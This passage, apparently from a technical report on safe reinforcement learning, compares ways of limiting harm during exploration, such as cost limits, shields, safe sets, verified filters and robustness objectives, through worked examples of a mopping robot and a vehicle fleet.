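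- *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as a violation if any safety penalty occurs in it, but does this in separate test runs.
- *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a method designed around signals at each step on Safety Gymnasium, a later set of tasks in the style of Safety Gym. It has to note the mismatch, because the benchmark is built around expected cost per episode.

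The expected-cost form is also used outside robotics. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) applies the CMDP to planning and scheduling problems in areas such as power and chemicals. Engineers can use a low "violation rate" from any of this literature in a safety case only if they know which episodes it covers. A rate measured in test runs may be good evidence about the finished system, but it doesn't show how much harm was done while training it.

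### A limit on every step

Some conditions should hold all the time. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write such a limit as

k(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t

where k is a number that is positive when the state sₜ is unsafe. For the mopping robot, k could be 30 minus the distance in centimetres between the mop and the nearest live socket. The robot then breaches the limit whenever the distance falls below 30 centimetres, however rarely that happens.

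Günster and colleagues note that nobody can enforce this absolutely where chance plays a part. Someone might kick an extension lead towards the mop. The usual substitute limits the probability of a breach at each step:

P(k(sₜ) > 0) ≤ η for every step t

A small η can give a false impression of safety. If η is one in 1,000, an episode has 1,000 steps and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in the episode can be as high as 63 per cent.

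A system can also meet a limit on its current state when it is too late to avoid breaking it, as when a vehicle is about to hit a wall. Günster and colleagues therefore distinguish safe states, which meet the limit now, from feasible states, from which the policy will keep meeting it. Engineers can make the limit take effect sooner by placing it on a quantity that changes earlier, such as the distance to the wall minus the vehicle's stopping distance.

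### The chance of ever reaching a forbidden state

For some harms, once is too often. If F is the set of forbidden states, the objective is

P(the system enters F at any time in training) ≤ δ

A limit on the chance of any collision during training applies to all episodes together, so the more episodes there are, the safer each one has to be. If every episode has the same independent chance p of a collision, the chance of at least one in N episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below 5 per cent over 10,000 episodes, p must be no more than about 5 in a million. An expected-cost limit of 0.1 per episode, with each collision costing 1, allows a rate about 20,000 times as high.

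Trials alone can hardly support such a claim. The firm would need about 584,000 episodes without a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that p was low enough, which is 58 times as many as the training contains. Most of the support would have to come from something other than trials, such as a fixed override.

The objective also treats one collision the same as 200, since the system has entered F in both cases. It needs an additional rule for what to do after the first entry, which will usually be to stop training.

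### Always being able to return

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that exploration can trap a system in a state it cannot leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) had already turned that concern into an objective in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They observed that the guarantees for most exploration methods assumed ergodicity, meaning that the system can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo every mistake. That assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, or for a skier who can enter a valley with no lift.

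Their objective imagines that an operator may recall the system at some time T:

P(the system gets home from s_T by following π_r) ≥ δ

Here s_T is the state at the time of the recall and π_r is a return policy. For a helicopter learning to fly, a δ of 0.98 means that it can land safely with at least 98 per cent probability when the operator ends the experiment. A stricter version also requires it to return home within a set number of steps.

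The probability includes the system's uncertainty about its surroundings, which rules out some shortcuts. Checking that a way home exists is not enough. If a robot knows that one of two corridors leads home but not which, and a wrong turn is final, a way home exists but the robot has no return policy it can rely on. A list of safe states is not enough either, because the same action in the same state can belong to a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on what the system does next. Calculating the probability from an average of all possible maps can also make a dangerous route look safe.

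Moldovan and Abbeel tested the idea on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. With no limit, it soon got stuck in one. At a δ of 0.98 it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by more than twice as much as it had with no limit, and at 0.70 by eleven times as much. It could not explore at all at a δ of 1. When they calculated the limit from the average map, the rover did as badly as it had with no limit.

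In this experiment, a moderate restriction increased learning because a stranded rover stops learning. However, the result comes from one simulated landscape full of traps, and the rover that learned most was allowed a 30 per cent chance of being unable to return, a risk few operators would accept on a real mission.

Deciding whether a policy with the required δ exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel instead check a stricter condition that is easier to compute, but this rejects some safe plans. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later achieved similar guarantees with less computation.

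Ray and colleagues consider recoverability a flawed definition of safety because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, it would forbid a surgical robot from removing a tumour. Recoverability can also be too lenient. A mopping robot that soaks a live socket and then drives back to its dock has returned home, even though it may have started a fire. Unless the definition of "home" includes the condition of the surroundings, the objective mainly protects the robot and needs a separate limit on harm to everything else.

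### One training run under different limits

The vehicle with 200 collisions in 10,000 training episodes shows how much the forms differ. Suppose 150 of those collisions happened in the first 500 episodes.

| Limit | Result |
|---|---|
| The final policy has an expected cost of at most 0.1 per episode | Met, with an average of 0.001 |
| Every policy in training has an expected cost of at most 0.1 per episode | Breached, with an average of 0.3 over the first 500 episodes |
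| Training causes at most 100 collisions | Breached, with 200 |
| The vehicle touches no obstacle at any step | Breached at least 200 times |
| The chance of any collision in training is at most 5 per cent | Almost certainly breached, since 200 collisions would be extraordinarily unlikely |
| The vehicle can return to its depot when recalled, with a probability of at least 98 per cent | Unknown without a record of how often it was stranded |

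A developer could truthfully report that the vehicle "satisfied its safety constraint" on the strength of the top row alone.

### Choosing a form

The best guide to choosing a limit is how easily people can repair the harm. If the vehicle scuffs a cardboard box, a limit on expected or total cost is enough, because a few more scuffs make little difference and the firm can pay for them. Injuries and deaths call for a limit on the probability that they ever happen. If the main danger is losing the system or leaving it stuck, a recoverability requirement addresses it directly. A system may need several of these limits at once, with a limit on every step as an early barrier. For example, the vehicle could have a budget of 50 scuffed boxes, a minimum distance from people at every step and a very small total probability of injuring anyone.

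The limit on harm during training also depends on where the vehicle learns. In a simulator, the firm can let the vehicle have 200 collisions to improve the final policy, though the count still helps forecast what the same learning method might do on a real vehicle. Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, since how people behave around a machine is hard to simulate. In real-world training, the limit must apply from the first episode.

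With a fleet, the firm has to decide whether the limit applies to each vehicle or to the whole fleet. If each of 100 vehicles has a 5 per cent chance of a collision in training, the chance of at least one collision across the fleet is 99.4 per cent. To keep the fleet's chance at 5 per cent, the firm would have to cut the chance per episode from 5 in a million to 5 in 100 million. Held and colleagues give the example of fewer than 0.1 expected major accidents per 100 million miles. Such a limit only makes sense for a fleet, because one car driving 12,000 miles a year would take more than 8,000 years to cover that distance.

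These figures assume that the vehicles fail independently. If all the vehicles receive the same faulty update overnight, they may all fail the next morning. An objective for a fleet should therefore also limit how many vehicles can try a new policy at once. Shared updates also let a hundred vehicles learn from one vehicle's collision, and a limit on the fleet's total harm gives the firm a reason to arrange this.

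### Strict limits and slow learning

The main objection to strict exploration limits is that they can prevent the learning they are supposed to make safe. In experiments by Ray and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk and complete tasks when its unsafe behaviour was not limited. Two methods that automatically raise the penalty for unsafe behaviour whenever the robot exceeds its limit kept it close to that limit, but it earned about 0 and 5 per cent, respectively, of the reward it earned without one. When Tomilin and colleagues tested four methods on a humanoid speed task, the only one that stayed within the limit throughout training barely learned the task.

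Tightening a limit can also reduce reward by more than loosening it increases reward. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit for one method from 25 to 15, its reward fell by much more than it rose when they raised the limit to 35. Günster and colleagues rejected a threshold of zero on their system's predicted future violations, partly because it left too little room to explore. Ray and colleagues point out that methods without a model of their surroundings or a memory of past events must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, which limits how safe their training can become.

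A system that starts with no knowledge cannot meet a strict limit. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves. They therefore assume that at least one policy is already known to stay below the limit, by some margin, in every situation consistent with what the engineers know. That knowledge may come from a simulator or from earlier data, and if it is wrong, the guarantee is wrong too.

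The usual reply to the objection is that restrictions can start tight and loosen as evidence accumulates. Held and colleagues do this with the robot arm whose torque they limited. They assume that the possible damage is proportional to the torque limit T, and require that

p × T ≤ D

where p is the measured rate of unsafe events and D is the expected damage they will accept. T starts below D, so the arm meets the requirement even if everything it does is unsafe. After each round of training, they add an allowance to p for what might get worse next time and set T to D divided by the result. If D is 0.5 and the rate with its allowance is 25 per cent, T is 2. If the arm improves until the rate is 5 per cent, T rises to 10.

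The accepted damage D stays the same, and only the torque limit changes. Günster and colleagues likewise keep a fixed cost budget and loosen their threshold when the system stays under that budget. Vignola and colleagues keep d fixed, and as new data rule out some of the worst possibilities, the system can try policies it previously had to avoid. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports a method that improved its performance on a real robot while meeting its constraint during learning, but it also finds a trade-off between caution and exploration.

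The safety case should make this distinction. A firm accepts more harm if it raises D from 50 collisions to 100 because learning is slow, whatever evidence it has collected, but it may accept no more harm than before if it allows higher speeds because the measured rate of unsafe events has fallen. The objective should fix the harm limit, state in advance which restrictions may loosen and on what evidence, and require them to tighten again when the evidence worsens. For example, if the arm's rate returned to 25 per cent, the formula would lower its torque limit back to 2.

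## Methods that keep exploration within limits, and what they prove

A firm that has set a limit on harm still needs a way to keep its system within that limit while the system learns. Some methods change the training, and others check each action before the system carries it out. Safe-set methods start with behaviour that engineers know to be safe and expand from there, and simulation lets the system make its early mistakes where they hurt nobody. Most of these methods come with a mathematical proof. In its safety case, the firm can claim only what the proof covers, and it needs separate evidence for the proof's assumptions.

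### Penalties that adjust themselves

Lagrangian methods let the training program find the size of the penalty for harm, so that engineers do not have to fix it beforehand. They give each policy the score

return − λ × (expected cost − d)

where d is the limit on expected cost per episode and λ, the multiplier, is the current size of the penalty. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and measure its average reward and cost.
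2. Change the policy to improve the score.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above d. Lower it, though never below zero, if the average cost was below d.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. λ reacts late to changes in the cost. Suppose the limit d is 25, the measured cost is 40, and the program adds 0.01 to λ for each unit of excess. λ then rises by 0.15, and it keeps rising as long as the cost is above 25, even if the cost is falling fast. When the cost reaches 25, λ is at its peak and the policy keeps becoming more cautious. λ then falls until the policy breaks the limit again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle of violations and excessive caution, and finds it worse when a neural network sets a different multiplier for each state.

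Several remedies come from control engineering. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel made λ respond to the current excess and its trend as well as to the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that change the cost and corrects for them. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

A Lagrangian method supports the claim that the finished policy's average cost is at most d, provided that training has converged on a solution. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time. Engineers can rarely prove that a large neural network has converged, so an assessor has to rely on tests of the finished policy, which would support the claim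 equally well however the team had found that policy.

### Keeping every update within the limit

Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 to control the cost during training as well as at the end. CPO uses data on the current policy to predict how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward among those that stay close to the current policy and have a predicted cost of at most d. If no such change exists, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

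The prediction is imperfect, so the proof allows some excess. In theory, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2β) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here β is the largest change CPO permits in one update, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices can alter the future cost from any single state. With common settings of β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and an ε of only 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. CPO may still stay near the limit in practice, but showing that requires cost records for every update.

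Barrier methods can give stronger guarantees. They add a term to the training objective that falls steeply as a policy's expected cost approaches the limit. The method in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explores by trying slightly altered copies of the current policy. Each update may use at most half of the remaining margin, which the method estimates conservatively from data. Under the paper's assumptions, all the policies and altered copies stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is the chance that the estimates for one update are wrong. For 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates, δ can be at most 0.00005.

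This supports a claim about the whole of training, but the claim still concerns each policy's average cost. It also requires a first policy that is already within the limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that has to find such a policy. Once it has found one, every later policy is safe with high probability, but the policies it tries beforehand may all break the limit. The paper bounds their total excess by the largest possible excess per episode times the number of episodes in the search. The number of episodes grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the episode length. A firm that already knows a safe policy can skip this search, so its safety case should include a separate claim that it knows one.

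### A shield for four states

A shield leaves training alone and checks actions. Engineers first write a model of the environment that contains the states, the actions, the probability of each next state and a list of forbidden states. The shield then works as follows:

1. For each state, a program called a model checker calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a forbidden state.
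2. It then calculates the risk of each action, which is the average of those probabilities over the states the action may lead to.
3. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold.
4. If every action is above the threshold, the shield allows only the safest.

An early version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), compared each action with the safest one available and blocked it if the difference in risk was too large.

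Suppose the mopping robot is two metres from a live socket and has to return to its dock. Its possible states are Far, Near (just outside the 30-centimetre limit), Dock and Breach. The threshold is 5 per cent.

| State | Action | Result in the model | Risk | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Detour | Dock, always | 0% | Allows |
| Far | Short cut | Dock 50%, Near 50% | 1% | Allows |
| Near | Back away | Dock 98%, Breach 2% | 2% | Allows |
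| Near | Keep mopping | Dock 70%, Breach 30% | 30% | Blocks |

The short cut has a 1 per cent risk because it leads to Near half the time, and backing away from Near fails 2 per cent of the time. The calculation leaves out the 30 per cent risk of continuing to mop there, because the shield will block that action.

Suppose the engineers estimated the 2 per cent from 50 trials on a dry floor, in which the robot slipped once, but on a freshly mopped floor it slips 20 per cent of the time. The true risk of the short cut is then 10 per cent, twice the threshold, but the shield still allows it. With the correct figure, the shield would block the short cut and the robot would always take the detour. In Near, the shield would make the robot back away with either figure, since no safer action exists, so the error in Near's slip rate leads to the wrong decision in Far.

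### What the threshold limits

Even with a perfect model, a shield with a 5 per cent threshold can allow a total risk above 5 per cent. In the example, the shield allows the short cut at each socket because each adds only 1 per cent. If the robot takes the short cut at ten sockets in a night, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. This can happen because the shield calculates only the risk from the current state onwards and leaves out the risk the robot has already taken.

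*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that common shields can allow unsafe policies, and that no shield can prevent this without also blocking some safe ones. The proof uses a small example in which a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability and the limit on total risk is 50 per cent. Recklessness in either room always leads to disaster, so a policy that is reckless in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless in both exceeds it. The shield's decision depends only on the room the robot is in. If it blocks recklessness there, it may be blocking a safe policy, and if it allows recklessness in both rooms, it allows an unsafe one.

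Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that at first allow only the safest actions. They add another choice only after checking that the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the overall limit. They compared these shields with older ones on four simulated tasks, with three kinds of agent and three limits. In a power-management task with a limit of 5 per cent, one older shield left a reward-seeking agent's risk at its full 47.9 per cent. A shield that ruled out all avoidable risk reduced this to zero and allowed 77.1 per cent of the agent's choices. The new shield, built from logs of earlier runs, kept the risk at 5 per cent and allowed 84.8 per cent of the choices.

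They also found that updating a shield between episodes preserves the guarantee, but updating it after every step can let an unsafe policy through, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself. A safety case should therefore record when the shield may change.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the two-room problem by requiring the agent, along with each action, to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. The agent could assign the whole budget to one room, and the shield would enforce that choice. For the model it uses, the shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. This supports the claim that the probability of a breach at any point in a run is at most p, the initial budget.

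### Shields that learn their probabilities

All these guarantees apply to the model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives strict guarantees for a shield that scales to larger problems, provided that engineers know the dynamics relevant to safety. They seldom do, so recent work replaces each probability in the model with an interval and computes the shield for the worst values in those intervals.

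Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the intervals from a fixed set of past data. If the system has taken an action N times in a state, each interval extends on both sides of the estimate by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability. For the robot's 50 trials and a δ of 5 per cent, this is 19 percentage points. The slip rate could then be as high as 21 per cent, which gives the short cut a worst-case risk of 10.6 per cent, and the shield blocks it. If the other probabilities were exact and the estimate stayed at 2 per cent, the firm would need about 290 trials before the shield could allow the short cut. A model has many probabilities, and Galesloot and colleagues divide the accepted error among them. With 10,000 transitions, each action needs about three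 and a half times as many trials for intervals of the same width.

Galesloot and colleagues use data collected before training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect data during exploration. The engineers list the possible transitions without their probabilities. The program counts the transitions that occur as the agent learns, and every 1,000 episodes it recalculates the intervals and the shield. The first shield is calculated without data and classifies almost every action as unsafe, so it mostly allows only the safest ones.

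A shield can block the actions that would show it is too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield when exploring. At each step, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of picking at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. When the researchers limited these random choices to actions the shield permits, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five test environments.

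The experiments covered 21 configurations, with 100 runs of each. In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield built from the true probabilities. In a task where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield and about 4 per cent with the learned shield. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, however, the final policy was unsafe 8.3 per cent of the time, above the 5 per cent threshold. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it there because less familiar routes had wider intervals and looked more dangerous.

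The length of the shield's lookahead also had a large effect on safety. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes ended unsafely, while with a lookahead of 100 steps none did.

These results are good evidence that a learned shield can reduce harm in small simulated worlds, the largest of which has 2,000 states. They do not prove a limit on harm during training, because the random steps bypass the shield and the default method for calculating intervals has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals with such a guarantee, but these need more data and were sometimes too wide to be useful. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead collect data before the shielded learning begins, from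 earlier runs or a simulator, so their guarantee can cover all of the shielded learning. The firm has to show separately that collecting the data was safe.

### Expanding a known safe set

Other methods do without a list of states and rely on the idea that similar settings have similar results. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best setting of a machine without trying an unsafe one. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for every setting and attaches an uncertainty to it, which is smallest near settings already tried. The search runs as follows:

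1. Begin with at least one setting that engineers know to be safe.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the safety measurements collected so far.
3. Add to the safe set any setting that must be safe, given the cautious end of the predictions and the fastest rate at which safety can change between settings.
4. Within the safe set, pick out the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the set, and try the most uncertain of them.
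5. Repeat with the new measurement.

Suppose the mopping robot, moving at 10 centimetres per second, stops with at least 20 centimetres to spare. If each extra centimetre per second reduces that margin by no more than 4 centimetres, every speed up to 15 centimetres per second must be safe. If the true figure is 8, the robot may stop 20 centimetres beyond the limit at 15 centimetres per second, a speed the method had certified.

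SafeOpt supports the strong claim that, with high probability, every setting tried during learning is safe. The claim depends on the starting setting being safe, a bound on how sharply safety can change between settings, and the choice of Gaussian process. Measurements can refute the bound but cannot prove it, because safety might change abruptly between two tested settings. An argument from physics, such as a calculation of braking forces, can support the bound better.

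*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* notes that SafeOpt has worked on real machines but handles only a few parameters and usually ignores how one action leads to the next. A 2017 extension to sequences of actions needed someone to reset the system at every step. The paper's own method, SOOPER, replaces the safe set with a cautious fallback policy, which engineers obtain from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the total is below the budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, SOOPER would allow an action with a forecast of 3 but not one with a forecast of 5.

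The system also practises in a model learned from its data, where an episode ends whenever the fallback would have taken over. This rewards it for finding behaviour that beats the fallback without triggering it. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the policy used in every episode of real-world learning keeps its expected discounted cost within the budget. It assumes that the fallback is safe in every plausible version of the environment, that the noise has a known form and that engineers know how sharply the environment can change from one state to the next. The proof uses a Gaussian-process type of model, while the experiments use neural networks, so the firm needs evidence that the networks' uncertainty estimates are as reliable as the proof requires. The firm also needs to translate the discounted budget into a limit on actual harm.

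### Formally verified filters

A filter can also apply a rule that someone has proved from equations of motion. For the mopping robot, the rule might be

vt + v² / 2b ≤ x − 30

where x is the distance to the socket in centimetres, v is the speed, t is the time until the next check and b is the braking strength. The first term on the left is how far the robot travels before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. If the inequality holds whenever the filter lets the robot continue, and the robot brakes otherwise, it always stops at least 30 centimetres from the socket. A theorem prover can check every step of that argument by computer. The rule applies to a random action as much as to a planned one, so it covers exploration from the first step.

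Suppose the robot moves at 20 centimetres per second, checks its distance every half second, and is assumed to brake at a rate b of 20 centimetres per second squared. It may continue until it is 50 centimetres from the socket. If the wet floor reduces b to 5, the robot needs 50 centimetres to stop, and its mop reaches the socket. The proof is still correct, but it assumed the wrong value of b.

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) leave such parameters open in the proof and estimate them while the system runs. The engineer specifies how the program may infer each parameter, and the framework ensures that the inference is statistically sound. The guarantee holds with a stated probability and covers both the proof and the estimates. For example, a filter could start with a b of 5 and keep the robot 80 centimetres from the socket. Once the data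 supported a b of at least 10, the filter could reduce the distance to 60 centimetres.

The safety case still needs evidence that the equations describe the machine, that the sensors measure x and v accurately and that the brakes respond on time. Some hazards are also hard to put into equations. Günster and colleagues begin with a filter that uses equations for the robot's movement to turn every action the policy proposes into one that respects a known constraint. They then let the system learn constraints that engineers cannot write down. As the system improves, it has fewer failures to learn from, so they store past failures separately to keep the learned constraint from becoming too optimistic. The filter can then cover more hazards, but its safety depends on a learned estimate as well as on the equations.

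### Making mistakes in a simulator

Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, so the safety case needs evidence that the policy stays within its limit during its first hours in the real world.

A team can transfer a policy in stages by training it in simulation, running the same actions on the simulator and the real machine to measure how far they differ, and then starting real-world learning under tight restrictions. Held and colleagues limited the torque of their robot arm. Their calculation assumes that the worst damage is proportional to the torque limit and that damage happens only when the arm breaks a stated safety constraint. They left the study of actual damage to others. A firm could check the proportionality by measuring the force of impacts on a dummy at several torques.

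SOOPER's theory also accounts for the difference between simulator and reality, using a bound on the error of each prediction. The fallback policy must then be safe in every environment within that bound. Suppose the simulator predicts the mopping robot's stopping distance to within 3 centimetres in all of 300 independent trials. The firm can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such trials would exceed that bound. But the theorem needs the bound to hold in every state, and the exceptions may all be beside the sockets. The firm should concentrate its trials there and widen the bound where it has few measurements.

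### The model as a claim

The guarantees of shields, safe sets, verified filters and simulators hold for the real system only as far as the model matches it. More data from the wrong conditions can make a robot less safe. If the firm ran 5,000 trials on a dry floor and the robot slipped in 100 of them, the upper end of the interval for the slip rate would be 3.9 per cent. The worst-case risk of the short cut would be about 2 per cent, and a shield designed to handle uncertainty would allow the short cut, which the shield based on 50 trials blocked. On the wet floor, the true risk would still be 10 per cent.

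Developers can reply that every safety argument about a machine depends on a model, and that a stated model is easier to criticise than an unstated one. That is a good reply if the safety case treats the model's accuracy as a claim. In Goal Structuring Notation, the firm would turn the assumption into a goal and attach evidence to it. For the robot's shield, the claim could have four parts:

- M1: The model includes every transition that can occur on the third floor at night.
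- M2: With 95 per cent confidence, every transition probability lies within its interval.
- M3: The trials behind M2 covered the floor conditions in which the robot will work.
- M4: The shield checks every action, including exploratory ones, and receives the correct state.

The firm can support M1 with a hazard analysis and a log of unexpected transitions. M2 needs the trial counts and the interval calculation. M4 needs software tests and sensor records. The adaptive shield that Brorholt and colleagues describe would fail M4 because of its random steps.

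M3 would have exposed the error in the example, since all the trials took place on a dry floor. The firm could repeat them on a wet floor and use the higher slip rate everywhere, or split Near into a wet and a dry state so that the shield blocks the shortcut only when the floor is wet. The second option restricts the robot less but needs a sensor to detect whether the floor is wet, which adds to M4.

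Uncertainty about the model also uses up part of the risk limit. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the intervals miss the true model, and a 5 per cent chance of a breach if they contain it. The total probability of a breach can then be almost 10 per cent. To keep it within 5 per cent, the firm could allow 1 per cent for the model and 4 per cent for the shield. Raising confidence in a single interval from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 44 per cent more trials.

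Some of this evidence is hard to collect safely, because the model has to be most accurate where mistakes are most dangerous. The mopping robot's developer can disconnect the sockets and let the robot slip beside them as often as necessary. A developer of self-driving cars can measure braking with dummies instead of pedestrians, but can't use them to learn how pedestrians react to the car. When safe tests can't provide the data, the developer has to use wider intervals, which make the shield more restrictive, or collect data cautiously under a simpler limit, such as a low speed.

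## Objectives for robustness to distributional shift

A slip rate measured on a dry floor is wrong for a wet one. Engineers can correct that error once they know about it, but a safety case also has to cover changes that happen after testing ends. It therefore needs a robustness objective, which limits harm in conditions that differ from the tested ones.

"The robot is robust to changes in lighting" is too vague to be such an objective. The firm has to name the conditions that may change, how far they may change, and what performance must survive. For the mopping robot, it could write:

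> In light between 50 and 500 lux, with all other conditions as tested, the robot brings its wet mop within 30 centimetres of a live socket less than once per 1,000 hours.

Lux is the unit of illumination, and this range runs roughly from a dim corridor to a bright office. The robot may clean badly in dim light without breaching the objective, which only requires it to keep its distance from the sockets. The firm could ask for more, such as a clean floor at 50 lux, or for less, such as a safe stop. A developer might call any of these robustness.

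### Four kinds of change

The probability of a particular run of the robot is a product of several terms:

p(s₀) × ∏ O(oₜ | sₜ) π(aₜ | oₜ) H(zₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

Here p gives the frequency of each starting situation s₀, and ∏ multiplies the terms for every step. O gives the probability of each sensor reading o in state s, and π is the robot's policy, which picks an action a from that reading. H describes what other people and machines do, written z, and T gives the probability of each next state. If the robot has stopped learning, π stays fixed, but any of the other four terms can change:

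- The inputs change (O). The firm replaces its white socket covers with grey ones, so the sockets look different to the camera although they are in the same places.
- The frequency of situations changes (p). Evening meetings leave chairs in the corridor on half of all nights, when it used to be one night in twenty.
- The dynamics of the environment change (T). A new floor polish makes the robot slide further when it brakes.
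- Other agents behave differently (H). Night staff learn that the robot always stops for them and start stepping into its path.

These changes weaken the test evidence in different ways. If only the frequencies change, the failure rate in each situation still holds, and the firm can recalculate the overall rate. Grey socket covers may lead the robot to choose a different action in the same place, so the firm has to test the robot's perception again. New polish doesn't affect which action the robot chooses, but it changes the result of that action, so any proof that relied on the old braking strength can no longer be relied on. Changes in staff behaviour are the hardest to test for beforehand, because staff develop new habits only after working beside the robot for a while.

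One event can cause several of these changes at once. Suppose the robot normally stops with 30 centimetres to spare, and that poor light and new polish each add 20 centimetres to its stopping distance. The robot passes a test of either change alone but fails when they occur together. An objective should therefore state whether its limits apply to one change at a time or to combinations.

### What an operating domain leaves open

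Many standards call the operating domain the operational design domain. For the mopping robot, it might cover the third floor between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., light between 50 and 500 lux, dry or damp floors, and at most three people in a room. Assessors should be able to check each condition with an instrument, a map or a timetable. "Normal lighting" is too vague, because two assessors could disagree about whether a particular night was inside the domain.

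The domain includes every combination of these conditions unless the firm excludes some. If the robot is safe in dim light and on damp floors but not when both occur together, the firm has to write that exception down.

An operating domain lists the conditions that can occur but not how often they occur. The robot can therefore fail more often without leaving its domain, as it did when it moved from corridors to kitchens. A complete set of objectives has to cover changes inside the domain as well as departures from it.

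### A limit for every part of the domain

One way to deal with changes inside the domain is to divide it into named parts and set a limit for each:

rₖ ≤ L for every part k

where rₖ is the failure rate in part k and L is the limit. If part k takes up a share qₖ of the robot's time, its overall rate is Σ qₖrₖ. The shares add up to 1, so the overall rate cannot exceed L however the robot divides its time. The firm does not have to predict that division.

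This protection requires a lot of testing. Four kinds of room and three levels of floor moisture make twelve parts. If each part needs about 3,000 hours without a breach, as the whole floor did earlier, the firm has to run a total of about 36,000 hours. Ten robots working ten hours a night would take about 360 nights.

The firm could set looser limits for rare parts, but then it would again depend on those parts staying rare. The mix of situations within a part can change too. If "kitchens" includes a small kitchen with sockets at floor level, the rate for kitchens will rise when the robot spends more time in that one. Smaller parts reduce this problem but require more testing.

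### A worst case over nearby distributions

Researchers in distributional robustness take a different approach. They measure how far the conditions of use are from the tested ones, and require the system to meet its limit in every case within a stated distance:

sup { Σ q(x) f(x) : D(q, p) ≤ ε } ≤ L

Here p(x) is the frequency of situation x in testing, q(x) is its frequency in use, and f(x) is the probability of failure in that situation. D measures the distance between the two distributions, ε is the largest distance the objective covers, and sup means the highest value over all permitted q.

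The same idea applies to the dynamics of the environment. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, write the safety constraint as

sup { J(π, T) : T in U } ≤ B

where J(π, T) is the expected discounted cost of policy π under dynamics T, U is the set of dynamics within the stated distance of those in training, and B is the cost budget. Among the policies that satisfy this constraint, they look for the one with the highest worst-case reward.

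The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. Suppose the robot always slides 20 centimetres in testing and always slides 22 centimetres on new polish. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, because it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on how similar they are. It would also be 1 if the robot slid 10 metres. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, would be infinite because the new outcome had a probability of zero in testing.

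Queeney and colleagues use optimal transport cost instead. This is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other. Moving probability from one outcome to another costs the amount moved times a chosen measure of the difference between the outcomes. For this measure, their experiments use the squared relative change in movement, averaged over the components of the state. A slide of 22 centimetres instead of 20 is a 10 per cent change, so its squared relative change is 0.1², or 0.01.

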